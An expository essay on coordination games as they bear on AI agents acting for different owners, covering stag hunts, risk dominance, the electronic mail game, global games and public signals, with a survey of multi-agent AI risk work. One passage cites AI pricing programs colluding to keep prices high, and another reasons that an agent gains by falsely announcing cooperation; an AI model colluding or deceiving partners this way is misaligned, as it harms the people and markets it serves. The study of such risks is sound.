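# Multi-agent coordination failures under imperfect observation of others' objectives

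## Coordination games, conventions and what agents cannot see

A coordination game is a situation with several stable joint outcomes, in which each agent's best action depends on what the others do. The usual example is traffic, where driving on either the left or the right works if everyone picks the same side. Economists and philosophers have used coordination games to explain money, language, technical standards and bank runs. These games matter for artificial intelligence because companies have begun to hand decisions to AI agents, programs that act for an owner with little supervision, and those agents interact with other owners' agents whose aims and habits they cannot see.

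Suppose two AI agents buy parts for two different companies. Each can place a small order on its own, which always works, or commit to sharing a full container from a cheaper factory, which works only if the other commits too. An agent that commits alone gets nothing. Neither can read the other's instructions, and neither learns the other's choice before making its own.

Game theorists call this kind of problem a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau's discourse on inequality. A party of hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but any one of them can slip away and catch a hare alone. The table gives a version for two agents, and each cell lists the agent's payoff first and its partner's second.

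| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Agent hunts hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A hare hunter does slightly better when its partner hunts the stag (3 instead of 2), because nobody else is chasing hares. For the two buyers, this would be a shorter queue at the small supplier. Two of the four cells, stag/stag and hare/hare, are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither agent gains by changing only its own action. Both agents prefer stag/stag, but neither can bring it about alone.

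### The belief threshold

Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that its partner will hunt stag. Hunting stag pays 4 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, so it is worth 4p on average. Hunting hare pays 3 if the partner hunts stag and 2 otherwise, so it is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p on average. Stag is worthwhile when 4p is at least 2 + p, which means p must be at least 2/3. This minimum is the game's belief threshold. An agent with p = 0.6 should hunt hare, which is worth 2.6 on average against 2.4 for stag, even though it thinks its partner will probably hunt stag.

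An agent is indifferent between the two actions when it believes the other will hunt stag with probability exactly two-thirds. The game therefore has a third equilibrium, in which both agents hunt stag with that probability and neither has a reason to change. This equilibrium is fragile because any shift in an agent's belief makes one action strictly better.

The same threshold follows from the deviation losses, which are what an agent gives up by leaving an equilibrium on its own. At stag/stag, switching to hare lowers an agent's payoff from 4 to 3, a loss of 1. At hare/hare, switching to stag lowers it from 2 to 0, a loss of 2. The threshold is the loss at hare/hare divided by the sum of the two losses, which is 2/3.

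In their 1988 book on choosing among equilibria, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used two criteria that select different equilibria in this game. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every agent at least as much as any other equilibrium does, as stag/stag does here. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two agents' deviation losses. Stag/stag scores 1 × 1 = 1 and hare/hare scores 2 × 2 = 4, so hare/hare is risk-dominant. A quicker test for symmetric games with two actions is to compare each action's average payoff when the partner is equally likely to choose either action. Stag averages 2 and hare averages 2.5.

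Payoff dominance depends only on the equilibrium payoffs, while risk dominance also depends on the payoffs when agents choose different actions, so it can change even if the equilibrium payoffs don't. If an insurer paid 1 to any agent that hunted stag alone, the loss at hare would fall from 2 to 1, the threshold would fall to 1/2, and neither equilibrium would risk-dominate the other. Raising the payoff of a successful stag hunt from 4 to 5 would also lower the threshold to 1/2, but probably at greater expense, since someone would have to pay the bonus after every successful hunt.

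When payoff dominance and risk dominance favor different equilibria, Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, although they knew that the justification was questionable, as van Damme and Carlsson (1993) point out in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*. Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995 and sided with risk dominance. The case for payoff dominance relies on Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining: both agents know that they would agree on stag if they could talk, so they can choose it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson reply that this comes close to assuming collective rationality instead of deriving it from what each agent has reason to do. They offer a bet as a test of intuition. You win $10,000 if a certain other person accepts a similar bet, and lose $90,000 if that person declines. Both accepting is the payoff-dominant outcome, but accepting has a positive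 expected payoff only if you are more than 90% confident that the other person will accept. They think many people would hesitate even after talking to the other person.

Robert Aumann had already given a reason to distrust what players say they will do. In the game above, an agent that plans to hunt hare gets 3 if its partner hunts stag and only 2 otherwise. An agent therefore wants its partner to hunt stag whatever it plans to do itself, so its promise to hunt stag gives the partner no information. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), a survey of laboratory coordination games, includes as a prominent case the stag hunts of Russell Cooper and colleagues, in which coordination failure was endemic when players could not communicate and disappeared when both could send messages. This result leaves Aumann's argument largely untested, because hare paid 800 whatever the other player did,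 against 1,000 for a joint stag hunt, and a player hunting hare had nothing to gain by persuading a partner to hunt stag.

### Conventions, and two ways to fail

People usually follow conventions instead of solving these problems from scratch each time. *The Economics of Convention* (Young, 1996) defines a convention as an equilibrium that everyone expects in an interaction that has more than one equilibrium. Each agent conforms because it expects the others to, and it has no reason to stop while that expectation lasts.

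The philosopher David Lewis gave a stricter account in 1969, which is still arguably the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). Lewis also requires that each person prefer that everyone else conform, and that the whole arrangement be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Hare hunting fails the preference requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) credits this point to Seumas Miller, who used a stag hunt in which a hare hunter gets the same payoff whatever the partner does, and so has no preference for the partner to hunt hare too. The failure is clearer with the payoffs above, because a hare hunter would prefer its partner to hunt stag. Young's definition counts hare/hare as a convention, which is an advantage for studying coordination failure,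 because a group stuck on the worse of two stable patterns is exactly what needs explaining.

Devetag and Ortmann note that researchers use "coordination failure" in two senses. It can mean that the agents reach no equilibrium, or that they reach one that is not payoff-dominant. In the running example, one agent may hunt stag for 0 while the other hunts hare for 3, or both may hunt hare and get 2 each. The mismatch has a lower total payoff (3 against 4), but it is easier to notice because the stag hunter gets nothing and has a reason to try something else. Under hare/hare, every agent sees what it expected and has made the best reply to it, and a test that only counted matching actions would score the outcome as a success.

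Mismatches often arise when two internally well-coordinated groups meet. Young's example is the Australian railways, where New South Wales and Victoria had different track gauges until recently, so every train between Sydney and Melbourne needed a mechanical switch. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, tested the same problem in a small driving experiment. They trained one language model, a version of GPT-3.5, on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which require pulling over to the left. A separate model described each traffic scene to both. The trained models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while the base models failed in only 2 of 40. Because the researchers created the mismatch themselves, the experiment shows how much a mismatch impairs coordination,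 but not how often AI agents would encounter one on real roads.

The classic evidence that a group can get stuck on a worse convention comes from people. In a 1990 experiment that Devetag and Ortmann describe, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had groups of 14 to 16 choose numbers from 1 to 7. Each player's pay depended on their own number and the lowest number chosen in the group. If everyone chose 7, each earned 1.30. If everyone chose 1, each earned 0.70. A player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned 0.10. Groups quickly moved to everyone choosing 1, the worst of the seven equilibria, but pairs who stayed together from round to round reached the best one. After reviewing later experiments, Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is likely to be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it, so the result for large groups should not be treated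 as a general law.

### What an agent may fail to see

In the running example, only the partner's choice is uncertain. Uncertainty about what other agents will do is called strategic uncertainty. In *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty*, Morris and Shin (2002) also include uncertainty about others' beliefs, and about their beliefs about beliefs, and separate all of it from uncertainty about the underlying facts. They take an example from the economist Lawrence Summers, in which several lenders have each put $10 into a borrower. A lender who stays earns $1 if the borrower survives and loses the $10 if it goes bankrupt, while a lender who withdraws today gets the money back. All the lenders know these figures. If a single withdrawal is enough to cause bankruptcy, a lender needs to be at least 10/11, or about 91%, sure that nobody else will withdraw for staying to be worthwhile. If there are nine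 other lenders who decide independently, each must be about 99% likely to stay. Summers expected that the lenders would be unable to reach the good outcome, in which they all stay.

So agents can fail to coordinate with all the facts in front of them. Usually they lack some of the facts as well. An agent may be unable to see:

- the payoffs in force: neither buyer knows whether the cheap factory still has stock;
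- the others' objectives: the other company may have told its agent to beat its rival, whatever the price;
- the others' past actions: the records show that last month's shared order fell through, but not which of a dozen buyers pulled out;
- the convention or beliefs the others hold: a buyer willing to share a container cannot tell whether its partner expects sharing or separate orders.

Game theorists often treat objectives as part of the payoffs, since a payoff is how much an agent values an outcome. It helps to keep objectives separate from the other facts that affect payoffs, because doubts about them are resolved differently. Two agents unsure about a factory's stock could both, in principle, look it up, but an agent unsure what its partner wants can only settle the doubt with a fact about the partner.

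Unlike the other three, doubt about the payoffs in force moves the belief threshold itself. If there is a 10% chance that the stag has left the forest, so that a joint hunt yields nothing while hares yield the same as before, a joint hunt is worth 3.6 on average and the threshold rises from 67% to about 77%. If the chance is 25%, a joint hunt is worth 3, the same as hunting hare beside a stag hunter, so stag has no advantage even with a partner who is certain to turn up. Doubt about the payoffs also has a subtler effect, because each agent is unsure what the other has seen. This effect is isolated in models called global games, in which each agent receives a private and slightly noisy signal of the payoffs.

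An agent unsure of its partner's objectives still needs a two-thirds chance that the partner will hunt stag before it should do the same, but that chance is lower if the partner might have objectives that favour hare. Suppose a partner cares only about its lead over the other agent. Against a stag hunter, it leads by 3 if it hunts hare and by 0 if it hunts stag. Against a hare hunter, it is level if it hunts hare and 3 behind if it hunts stag. It will therefore always hunt hare. If more than a third of possible partners are like this, an ordinary agent should hunt hare too, even if all the other ordinary agents would hunt stag. If a fifth are like this, hunting stag can still be the better choice, but only if the other ordinary agents hunt stag at least five times in six.

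Agents can learn about each other from past actions, but they may see only part of the record. In the number-choosing experiment, players learned only their own pay after each round. From that they could work out the lowest number in the group, but not whether one player or ten had been cautious. Even a full record of actions would not show whether a partner that hunted hare last time was competitive, thought the stag was gone, or expected everybody to hunt hare. The reason matters because better information about the stag would bring back a partner that thought it was gone, but would not change the behavior of a competitive one. Experiments in which language models choose the safe action are ambiguous in the same way.

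In the driving experiment, by contrast, both models had the same known objective, to let the emergency vehicle through, but neither could observe the rule that the other had learned. Machine-learning researchers call this zero-shot coordination, meaning coordination with a partner one has never trained or played with. More information about the payoffs would not have helped either model, because pulling left together and pulling right together were both good outcomes.

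### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sort the failures of multi-agent systems by what the agents want and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination, as they define it, occurs when agents share a clear objective but fail to align their behaviour to achieve it. The objective must be identical, as it is for teammates who win or lose together but not for two agents that each want the same prize for themselves. Conflict occurs when agents with different but overlapping objectives reach an outcome that could be improved for at least one of them without making the others worse off. Collusion is unwelcome cooperation, as when pricing programs that should compete in a market keep prices high together. Hammond and colleagues treat private information as a risk factor that can contribute to several of these failures,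 not as a failure in itself.

Taken strictly, this scheme classifies the stag hunt example as conflict. Both agents prefer stag/stag to every other outcome, but they rank the two mismatched outcomes in opposite order because each would rather be the one with the hare. Hammond and colleagues also allow for miscoordination when agents' interests overlap substantially but not completely. Their example is two self-driving cars on one road, where a collision would harm either far more than overtaking could benefit it. A stag hunt with a large enough prize fits that looser description.

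The label affects what to expect from more capable agents. Hammond and colleagues think that miscoordination will tend to recede as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse. They argue that when agents have identical preferences, one can announce an action and the rest can follow, because the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. Two stag hunters cannot rely on this, because an agent that has privately settled on hare gains 1 whenever its partner believes its announcement of stag. Greater fluency does not remove this incentive to lie.

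## How a small doubt about payoffs leads to the safe outcome

Two agents who exchange messages can fail to coordinate even when neither has a reason to lie. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes two players, only one of whom learns which of two coordination games they are playing. Even after they pass the news back and forth any finite number of times, their situation differs sharply from one in which the game is common knowledge.

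Weinstein and Yildiz retell the argument with an investment game in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, and this version is the easiest to follow.

| | Partner invests | Partner stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent invests | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
| Agent stays out | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

Each agent gets θ (theta) if both invest in the joint project, and an agent that invests alone gets θ − 1. For two buyers sharing a container, θ would be each buyer's saving from the cheaper factory, and 1 would be the cost of the empty half to a buyer who orders alone. The game is a stag hunt in which an agent that chooses hare, meaning it doesn't invest, always gets 0.

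Suppose both agents know θ. Whatever the partner does, investing is better if θ is above 1, and staying out is better if θ is below 0. For values in between, both investing and both staying out are equilibria, and both agents prefer investing together. Investing is worth θ minus the probability that the partner stays out, so the belief threshold is 1 − θ. At θ = 0.4, an agent needs to be 60% sure that its partner will invest. Investing is risk-dominant when θ is above 1/2, and staying out is when θ is below it.

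### The electronic mail game

Suppose that θ is either 0.4 or −0.4, with equal probability, and that only the first agent sees which. If the project is bad, no messages are sent. If it is good, the first agent's computer automatically sends a message to the second agent's computer, which automatically confirms receipt. The first computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each agent sees how many messages its own computer has sent and received, then decides whether to invest. Weinstein and Yildiz assume that half of all messages are lost, but the argument also works with a more reliable channel, so suppose the loss rate is 1%. When the project is good, the computers will then send about 100 messages on average.

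Each possible message count settles what the agent at the next count should do:

1. A first agent that sees −0.4 stays out.
2. A second agent that has received nothing knows that either the project is bad or the first message got lost. The first explanation is about 99% likely, so it stays out.
3. A first agent that has sent one message and heard nothing back knows that the project is good. Either its message got lost, which had a 1% chance, or the message arrived and the reply got lost, which had a 0.99% chance. It is therefore slightly more likely than not that the second agent received nothing and will stay out. The first agent needs to be 60% sure of its partner and is less than 50% sure, so it stays out.
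4. A second agent that has received one message and confirmed it, but has heard nothing since, faces the same odds. Either its confirmation got lost, in which case the first agent is in the position just described and stays out, or the next message did. It stays out too.

The fourth step repeats for any number of confirmations. Even after fifty, each agent stays out, although it knows that the project is good, knows that the other knows, and so on through dozens of levels. A more reliable channel would not help, because if the loss rate is e, the probability that an agent's own last message was the one lost is 1/(2 − e), which is more than one-half however small e is.

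The result depends on the size of the payoff. If the good project were worth 0.6, the belief threshold would be 40%, and the first agent in step 3 could invest because it would see a nearly 50% chance that the second agent had received the message and would invest. The chain of reasoning would stop there, and joint investment would remain an equilibrium. This kind of unravelling can affect only outcomes that require an agent to be more than 50% confident that the other will act as needed.

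### Private signals and the cutoff at one-half

Few real agents exchange automatic confirmations, but nearly all measure things with some error. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) proved that in global games with two agents and two actions, as the error in the private signals shrinks to zero, eliminating actions that no reasonable agent would take leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium.

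Morris and Shin (2000) work this out for the investment game in *Global Games*. Before the agents observe anything, every value of θ is equally likely. Each agent then sees a signal x, which equals θ plus its own error, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. An agent with signal x expects θ to be x and thinks its partner's signal is as likely to be above x as below it.

Take σ = 0.1 and begin with low signals. An agent with a signal below 0 expects even a joint investment to lose money, so it stays out. Now consider an agent with a signal of 0.1. It expects the project to be worth something, but it puts a 24% chance on its partner having a signal below 0 and therefore staying out. Investing is worth at most 0.1 − 0.24, or −0.14, so this agent should stay out as well. In general, if partners with signals below some number k are sure to stay out, investing at signal x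 is worth at most

x − Φ((k − x)/(√2 σ)),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value. With k = 0 this rules out investing for all signals up to about 0.15. Both agents can work that out, so k rises to 0.15, and the same calculation rules out investing up to 0.25. Further rounds move the boundary to 0.31, 0.36, 0.40 and 0.43.

The same reasoning works from the other end. An agent with a signal above 1 invests, so an agent with a signal a little below 1 expects that its partner will probably invest, and it invests too. Successive rounds lower the boundary above which agents invest to 0.85, 0.75, 0.69 and so on. The two boundaries meet at 1/2. An agent exactly at the meeting point must be indifferent between investing and staying out. It believes that its partner is equally likely to be on either side, so its expected payoff from investing is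 x − 1/2, which is zero only at x = 1/2. Smaller errors make the steps shorter and more numerous, but the boundaries still meet at 1/2.

At θ = 0.4, the agents would each gain 0.4 by investing together. When σ is 0.1, each agent invests only if its error carries its signal above 1/2, which has a 16% chance. Both invest about 2.5% of the time and only one invests about 27% of the time, so each agent loses 0.07 on average compared with never investing. When the errors are tiny, the mismatches disappear, and both agents stay out and earn 0. More accurate signals therefore remove one of the two kinds of coordination failure, the mismatches, but not the other. The agents still forgo every project worth between 0 and 1/2, although each can see almost perfectly that the project is worth having.

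Suppose that σ is 0.006 and both agents receive a signal of 0.4. By Morris and Shin's formula, each agent is at least 99% sure that θ is above 0.2, at least 99% sure that the other is at least 99% sure of this, and so on through ten levels. Both still stay out, although they could safely settle on investing if it were common knowledge that θ was above 0.2.

A small doubt about payoffs can also lead agents to the joint action, if that action is risk-dominant. At θ = 0.6, agents who know θ could both stay out, since each would be right to stay out if it expected the other to. If they instead receive slightly noisy signals of θ, both invest. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, hunting stag is the better choice only if an agent is more than two-thirds confident that the other will do the same. Stag is therefore not risk-dominant, and a small doubt about payoffs leads both agents to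 hunt hare.

According to Morris and Shin, an agent can reach the same choice without working through ten levels of beliefs about beliefs. It estimates θ from its signal, assumes that every proportion of the others investing is equally likely, and takes the best action under that assumption. They call this the Laplacian action, after the mathematician Laplace's advice to treat unknown possibilities as equally likely. The assumption is false for an agent whose estimate is well above or below the cutoff, since nearly everyone will do the same thing, but it still leads to the equilibrium action.

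The rule also covers larger groups if all the agents have the same payoffs and two actions. If the loss is proportional to the number of missing partners, the cutoff stays at 1/2 for any number of agents. If the project fails unless everyone joins, the cutoff rises quickly with group size. An agent in a group of three should treat zero, one or two others investing as equally likely, which gives it a one-third chance of success and a cutoff of 2/3. In a group of ten, the cutoff is 0.9. The rising cutoff fits the number-choosing experiment, where large groups did much worse than fixed pairs. However, those players knew the payoffs exactly, and the model does not explain how they learned.

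A single cutoff also lets analysts calculate an intervention's effect, which is hard when a model has two equilibria and no way to choose between them. Suppose an insurer pays 0.3 to any agent that invests alone. The cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.35, so two agents with a project worth 0.4 now invest. If their signals are accurate, the insurer will rarely have to pay, because neither agent will be left investing alone. Economists use the same approach for bank runs and currency attacks. *Multiple equilibria?* (Anand and König, 2026), a discussion paper from Germany's central bank, recommends it for judging when liquidity support, disclosure rules or capital surcharges would make a financial system more stable.

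### Knowing one's own payoff but not the partner's

So far the agents have been unsure about a payoff they share. Each buyer may instead know exactly what the container is worth to its own company and be unsure only of what it is worth to the other company.

Morris and Shin show that the earlier argument also works when x₁ replaces θ in the table for the first agent, x₂ replaces it for the second, and each agent sees only its own value. The agent's value then takes the place of its signal. An agent with a value below 0 never invests. If the two values tend to be close together, an agent with a value just above 0 thinks there is a good chance that its partner's is below 0, so it doesn't invest either. If an agent always thinks its partner's value is equally likely to be above or below its own, the cutoff is again 1/2.

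When values cluster around a known average, this last condition cannot hold exactly, because an agent with an unusually high value should expect its partner's to be lower. Ui (2001), in *Correlated Quantal Responses and Equilibrium Selection*, gives a condition under which only one equilibrium still survives, based on how much the values vary and how strongly they are correlated. In the investment game, if values follow a bell curve, their standard deviation must exceed roughly 0.4 × √((1 − r)/(1 + r)), where r is the correlation between the two agents' values.

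| Correlation between the agents' values | Standard deviation above which only one equilibrium survives |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 |

Two populations of agents each have an average value of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.05. In the first population, the correlation is 0.99. Only one equilibrium exists, with a cutoff of about 0.63, so almost nobody invests. The cutoff is above 1/2 because an agent with a value of 0.5 is well above average, so it suspects that its partner's value is slightly lower.

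In the second population the values are independent, and both conventions survive. Whatever its own value, an agent expects its partner's to be near 0.4. If the convention is to invest, an agent with a value of 0.05 will invest, because it expects a typical partner who will do the same. If the convention is to stay out, an agent with a value of 0.6 will stay out, because it expects a typical partner to stay out too. The reasoning that ran from one type of agent to the next no longer applies, because an unusual agent does not expect to meet another unusual agent.

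The second population also has a third equilibrium, in which agents invest if their value is above about 0.39, and 61% of them do. This is very close to the equilibrium of the game with a known θ of 0.4 in which each agent invests with probability 60%. In 1973 John Harsanyi used small independent shocks like these to explain how agents could appear to randomize when each was responding to its own private shock, an idea known as purification.

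Ui notes that Carlsson and van Damme had already put the two cases into one model. Each agent's payoff is the sum of a part that both agents share and a part of its own. When the individual part becomes very small, one equilibrium survives if the shared part varies, and Harsanyi's result follows if it doesn't.

So the source of the doubt matters as much as its size. If the two buyers are unsure of each other because demand for the finished product rises and falls for both companies, a small remaining difference between them can destroy a convention of sharing containers. If they are unsure because each company has its own unrelated quirks, the convention can survive if those quirks are small. Large quirks again leave only one equilibrium (see the first row of the table), because many agents then have values so high or so low that they act the same way whatever their partner does.

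The argument also requires that, at least in principle, some agents do best by staying out whatever the other agent does. In the first population, an agent with a value below 0 would be eight standard deviations from the average, and fewer than one agent in a quadrillion would be that far below it. Readers can reasonably doubt that real agents would base their choices on partners they will never meet. The requirement is easier to accept with a standard deviation of 0.2, since about one agent in 44 would have a value below 0. *Two-Player Binary Global Games Without Dominance Solvable States*, a 2026 paper, weakens the requirement for games with noisy signals.

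In that paper, payoffs can jump suddenly from one underlying game to another. When signals are noisy, these jumps can make an action dominant, and the risk-dominant equilibrium then spreads as before. The main application is to public goods that need more contributors in some states than in others.

The safe outcome can also arise when everybody knows everybody's payoffs. Morris and Shin describe agents spread along a line, where each agent cares only about what its neighbors do and the value of investing rises gradually from one end to the other. The mathematics is the same as with private signals, and only the agents located beyond 1/2 invest. If the value is below 1/2 everywhere and below 0 along one stretch, and agents care only about close neighbors, nobody on the line invests. The agents next to that stretch have about half their neighbors inside it, so they don't invest, and then neither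 do the agents next to them.

### Why the safe outcome is hard to dislodge

The concept of p-dominance, which generalizes risk dominance, helps explain these results. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each agent's equilibrium action is a best reply whenever the agent believes, with probability at least p, that all the others will play theirs. In the stag hunt with a belief threshold of 2/3, stag/stag is 2/3-dominant and hare/hare is 1/3-dominant. In a symmetric game with two agents and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one that is p-dominant for some p below 1/2.

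Common p-belief loosens common knowledge in a similar way. A fact is common p-belief if everyone assigns it probability at least p, everyone assigns probability at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. If a game's payoffs are common p-belief, the agents can play any of its p-dominant equilibria, because each is confident enough that the others will play their part.

In the investment game with private signals and every θ equally likely, it is never common p-belief that θ is above any given number if p is more than 1/2. For any cutoff, an agent whose signal falls exactly on it thinks there is an even chance that its partner's signal falls below. An equilibrium that needs two-thirds confidence therefore cannot be sustained, however accurate the signals are. It needs that confidence at every level of agents' beliefs about each other's beliefs, so 99% confidence at the first ten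 levels is not enough.

Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris turned this into a general test in 1997. They call an equilibrium robust if, whenever the payoffs are almost certain to be those of the original game, there is an equilibrium in which the agents almost always play the original one. They proved that an equilibrium is robust if it is p-dominant for values of p, one for each agent, that add up to no more than 1. Hare/hare is robust because 1/3 + 1/3 is less than 1. The proof relies on the fact that when the values of p add up to no more than 1, anything that is almost certain to be true is also almost certain to be common p-belief.

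The test is harder to pass with more agents. With ten identical agents, each must be willing to play its part in the equilibrium when it is only 10% confident that the others will play theirs. An equilibrium that fails this test can still be robust for other reasons, but some games have no robust equilibrium at all. One such game has only one Nash equilibrium, and every agent would do worse by deviating from it alone.

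### When the details of the noise matter

With two agents and two actions, the distribution of the errors does not affect which equilibrium survives. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extended the analysis to any number of agents and actions, for games in which a higher action by one agent makes higher actions more attractive to the others. They found that a single outcome still survives as the errors shrink to zero, but which one may depend on fine details of the error distribution.

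In their survey, Morris and Shin mention a failure of this kind with two agents and four actions, and another with three agents and two actions. They also describe a model of currency attacks with one large trader and many small ones, in which the outcome depends on whether the large trader has better information than the small traders. An analyst who knew every payoff in that market and knew that all the traders had excellent information still couldn't predict whether an attack would happen.

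*Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann, 2009) shows that, within the same class of games, the outcome selected does not depend on which feature of the payoffs the agents are unsure about. Two buyers, for example, could be unsure about the factory's price or the cost of shipping. Only the distribution of the errors can still affect the outcome, and it has no effect in two-agent games where one of the agents has just two actions.

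They also show that adding an action can change which of the original outcomes survives. In their model, lenders decide whether to refinance a borrower. The lenders inefficiently withdraw if they can only withdraw or extend an unsecured loan. Adding the option of a loan backed by collateral leads them to refinance with unsecured loans.

A three-action game in Morris and Shin's survey has the same feature. The table gives one agent's payoffs, and the game is symmetric.

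| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 4 | 0 | −6 |
| Agent plays B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent plays C | −3 | 0 | 2 |

If A and C were the only actions, C would be risk-dominant. Against a partner equally likely to play either, A averages −1 and C averages −0.5, so small doubts would lead both agents to play C and get 2 each. When B is also available, both agents play A in the robust equilibrium and get 4 each, though neither plays B. An agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to play A or C would now choose B, which pays 0 against either, so fear that the partner will play C no longer leads directly to playing C.

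### Other small doubts lead to other outcomes

Weinstein and Yildiz raise a more fundamental objection. They return to the electronic mail game, where the project is worth either 0.4 or −0.4, and change only the −0.4, to 1.2. If the first agent sees 1.2, it invests whatever its partner does. Half of all messages go missing, so a second agent that has received nothing thinks it two-thirds likely that the project is worth 1.2, and it invests. A first agent that has sent one message and heard nothing thinks it two-thirds likely that its partner has received nothing and will therefore invest. It needs that probability to be only 60%, so it invests too, and the same reasoning applies after any number of messages. In both versions, an agent may know that the project is worth 0.4, know that its partner knows, and so on through any number of levels. It stays out in the original version and invests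 in the new one because of the other possible value, which both agents have already ruled out.

They also prove that this holds more generally. If a game has finitely many possible beliefs and each action could conceivably be dominant, then for any action that survives the repeated elimination of unreasonable ones, some slight change to the agent's beliefs makes that action the only reasonable choice. The change can leave the first hundred levels of belief almost exactly as they were. An analyst who can check only a limited number of levels therefore cannot establish whether the agents will stay out or invest at θ = 0.4.

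In a second example, the agents' shared prior about θ becomes sharper as their private signals do, which has the same effect as a public signal. Yildiz's lecture slides, *Global Games*, show that the cutoff can then fall anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on where the prior is centered. For example, a prior centered on 0.82 can bring the cutoff down to 0.3, so two agents who both estimate the project at 0.4 would invest.

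One reply is that the version of the electronic mail game in which everyone stays out is closer to the game with a known θ than the version in which everyone invests. With the payoffs above, the reasoning that leads everyone to invest works only if the channel loses more than a third of its messages and the project started with a better than one-in-seven chance of being worth 1.2. The reasoning that leads everyone to stay out works even with a 1% loss rate and a 1% chance of a bad project. Kajii and Morris's test reflects this difference because it considers only cases in which the original payoffs were almost certain from the start. Weinstein and Yildiz accept that their second version would fail that test. They answer that the starting stage, in which nature draws θ, often never happened and is only a device the analyst invented to describe the agents' beliefs.

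Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016), in *Common belief foundations of global games*, offer a reply based only on agents' beliefs. An agent's rank belief is the probability it puts on its own payoff parameter being higher than its partner's. If the agents are nearly certain of each other's rank beliefs, nearly certain that they are nearly certain, and so on, each has only one reasonable action. Morris, Shin and Yildiz argue that this explains the results in global games, where small independent errors leave every agent thinking it equally likely to rank above or below its partner. In the version of the electronic mail game that leads to investment, the corresponding odds are two to one, which is enough to take the agents past the 60% they need.

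Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, objects to the assumption that any action could be dominant. The assumption drops all common knowledge about payoffs, which Penta considers too demanding a test in many settings. For example, two buyers may well have common knowledge that no container is worth shipping half empty. This would rule out a project worth 1.2, so Weinstein and Yildiz's argument for joint investment could not begin. The possibility of a worthless container could still lead both buyers to order separately.

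## Public information, sight of others' signals, and laboratory tests

Suppose a trade newspaper publishes a forecast of θ, the value of the joint project, and both buyers read it. The forecast improves each buyer's estimate of θ. Each buyer also learns one of the numbers the other is using, and both know this. Game theorists call an observation a public signal if all agents receive it and know that all have received it. A precise enough public signal can restore the conventions that private signals eliminate.

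### How precise a public signal must be

Morris and Shin work out the condition for the investment game. Call the forecast y and the standard deviation of its error τ (tau). Each private signal x has an error with standard deviation σ, as before. An agent's best estimate of θ is an average of the two numbers, with more weight on the more precise one:

(σ²y + τ²x)/(σ² + τ²).

Suppose agents invest when this estimate is above a cutoff κ (kappa), and consider an agent exactly at the cutoff. Without a forecast, it would think its partner equally likely to be above or below. With one, its guess depends on where κ lies. If κ is below y, the agent's private signal must have been lower than the forecast, so it expects its partner to have seen something higher and to invest. If κ is above y, it expects its partner to stay out. The probability it puts on its partner staying out is Φ(√γ(κ − y)), where

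γ = (σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²).

Investing is worth the agent's estimate minus this probability, so the agent at the cutoff is indifferent when

κ = Φ(√γ(κ − y)).

This equation has one solution for every forecast if γ is at most 2π (about 6.28), and three solutions for some forecasts if γ is larger. The 2π comes from the maximum slope of the normal cumulative distribution function. When κ rises slightly, the right-hand side rises by at most √(γ/(2π)) times as much, and the equation can have more than one solution only if that factor is above 1.

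When private signals have σ = 0.1 and the forecast is 0.4, the number of cutoffs depends on how accurate the forecast is. If the forecast's error has a standard deviation of 0.2, γ is about 3.5 and there is one cutoff, at 0.73. If the standard deviation is 0.1, γ is about 67 and there are three cutoffs. With the lowest, just above 0, agents invest in almost any project that they expect to be worth something. With the highest, just below 1, they stay out of almost everything. The third is at about 0.35. With private signals this accurate, there can be more than one cutoff only if the standard deviation of the forecast's error is below about 0.17.

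The public signal can have this effect even when it is much less accurate than the private ones. If σ is 0.01, a forecast with an error of 0.05 is accurate enough to allow several equilibria, although it is five times less accurate than each agent's private signal. An agent in this position almost ignores the forecast when it estimates θ. But to predict its partner's choice, it needs to know whether its partner's signal is slightly above or below its own, and the forecast helps with that.

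Even when only one equilibrium exists, agents respond to public news more strongly than its content warrants. Suppose σ is 0.1, τ is 0.2 and the forecast rises from 0.5 to 0.51. An agent concerned only with the project's value would need a private signal 0.0025 lower to offset the rise, while an agent that also considers its partner's reaction would need one about 0.039 lower, or 15 times as much. Morris and Shin call this ratio the publicity multiplier and suggest that it explains why financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers state the obvious.

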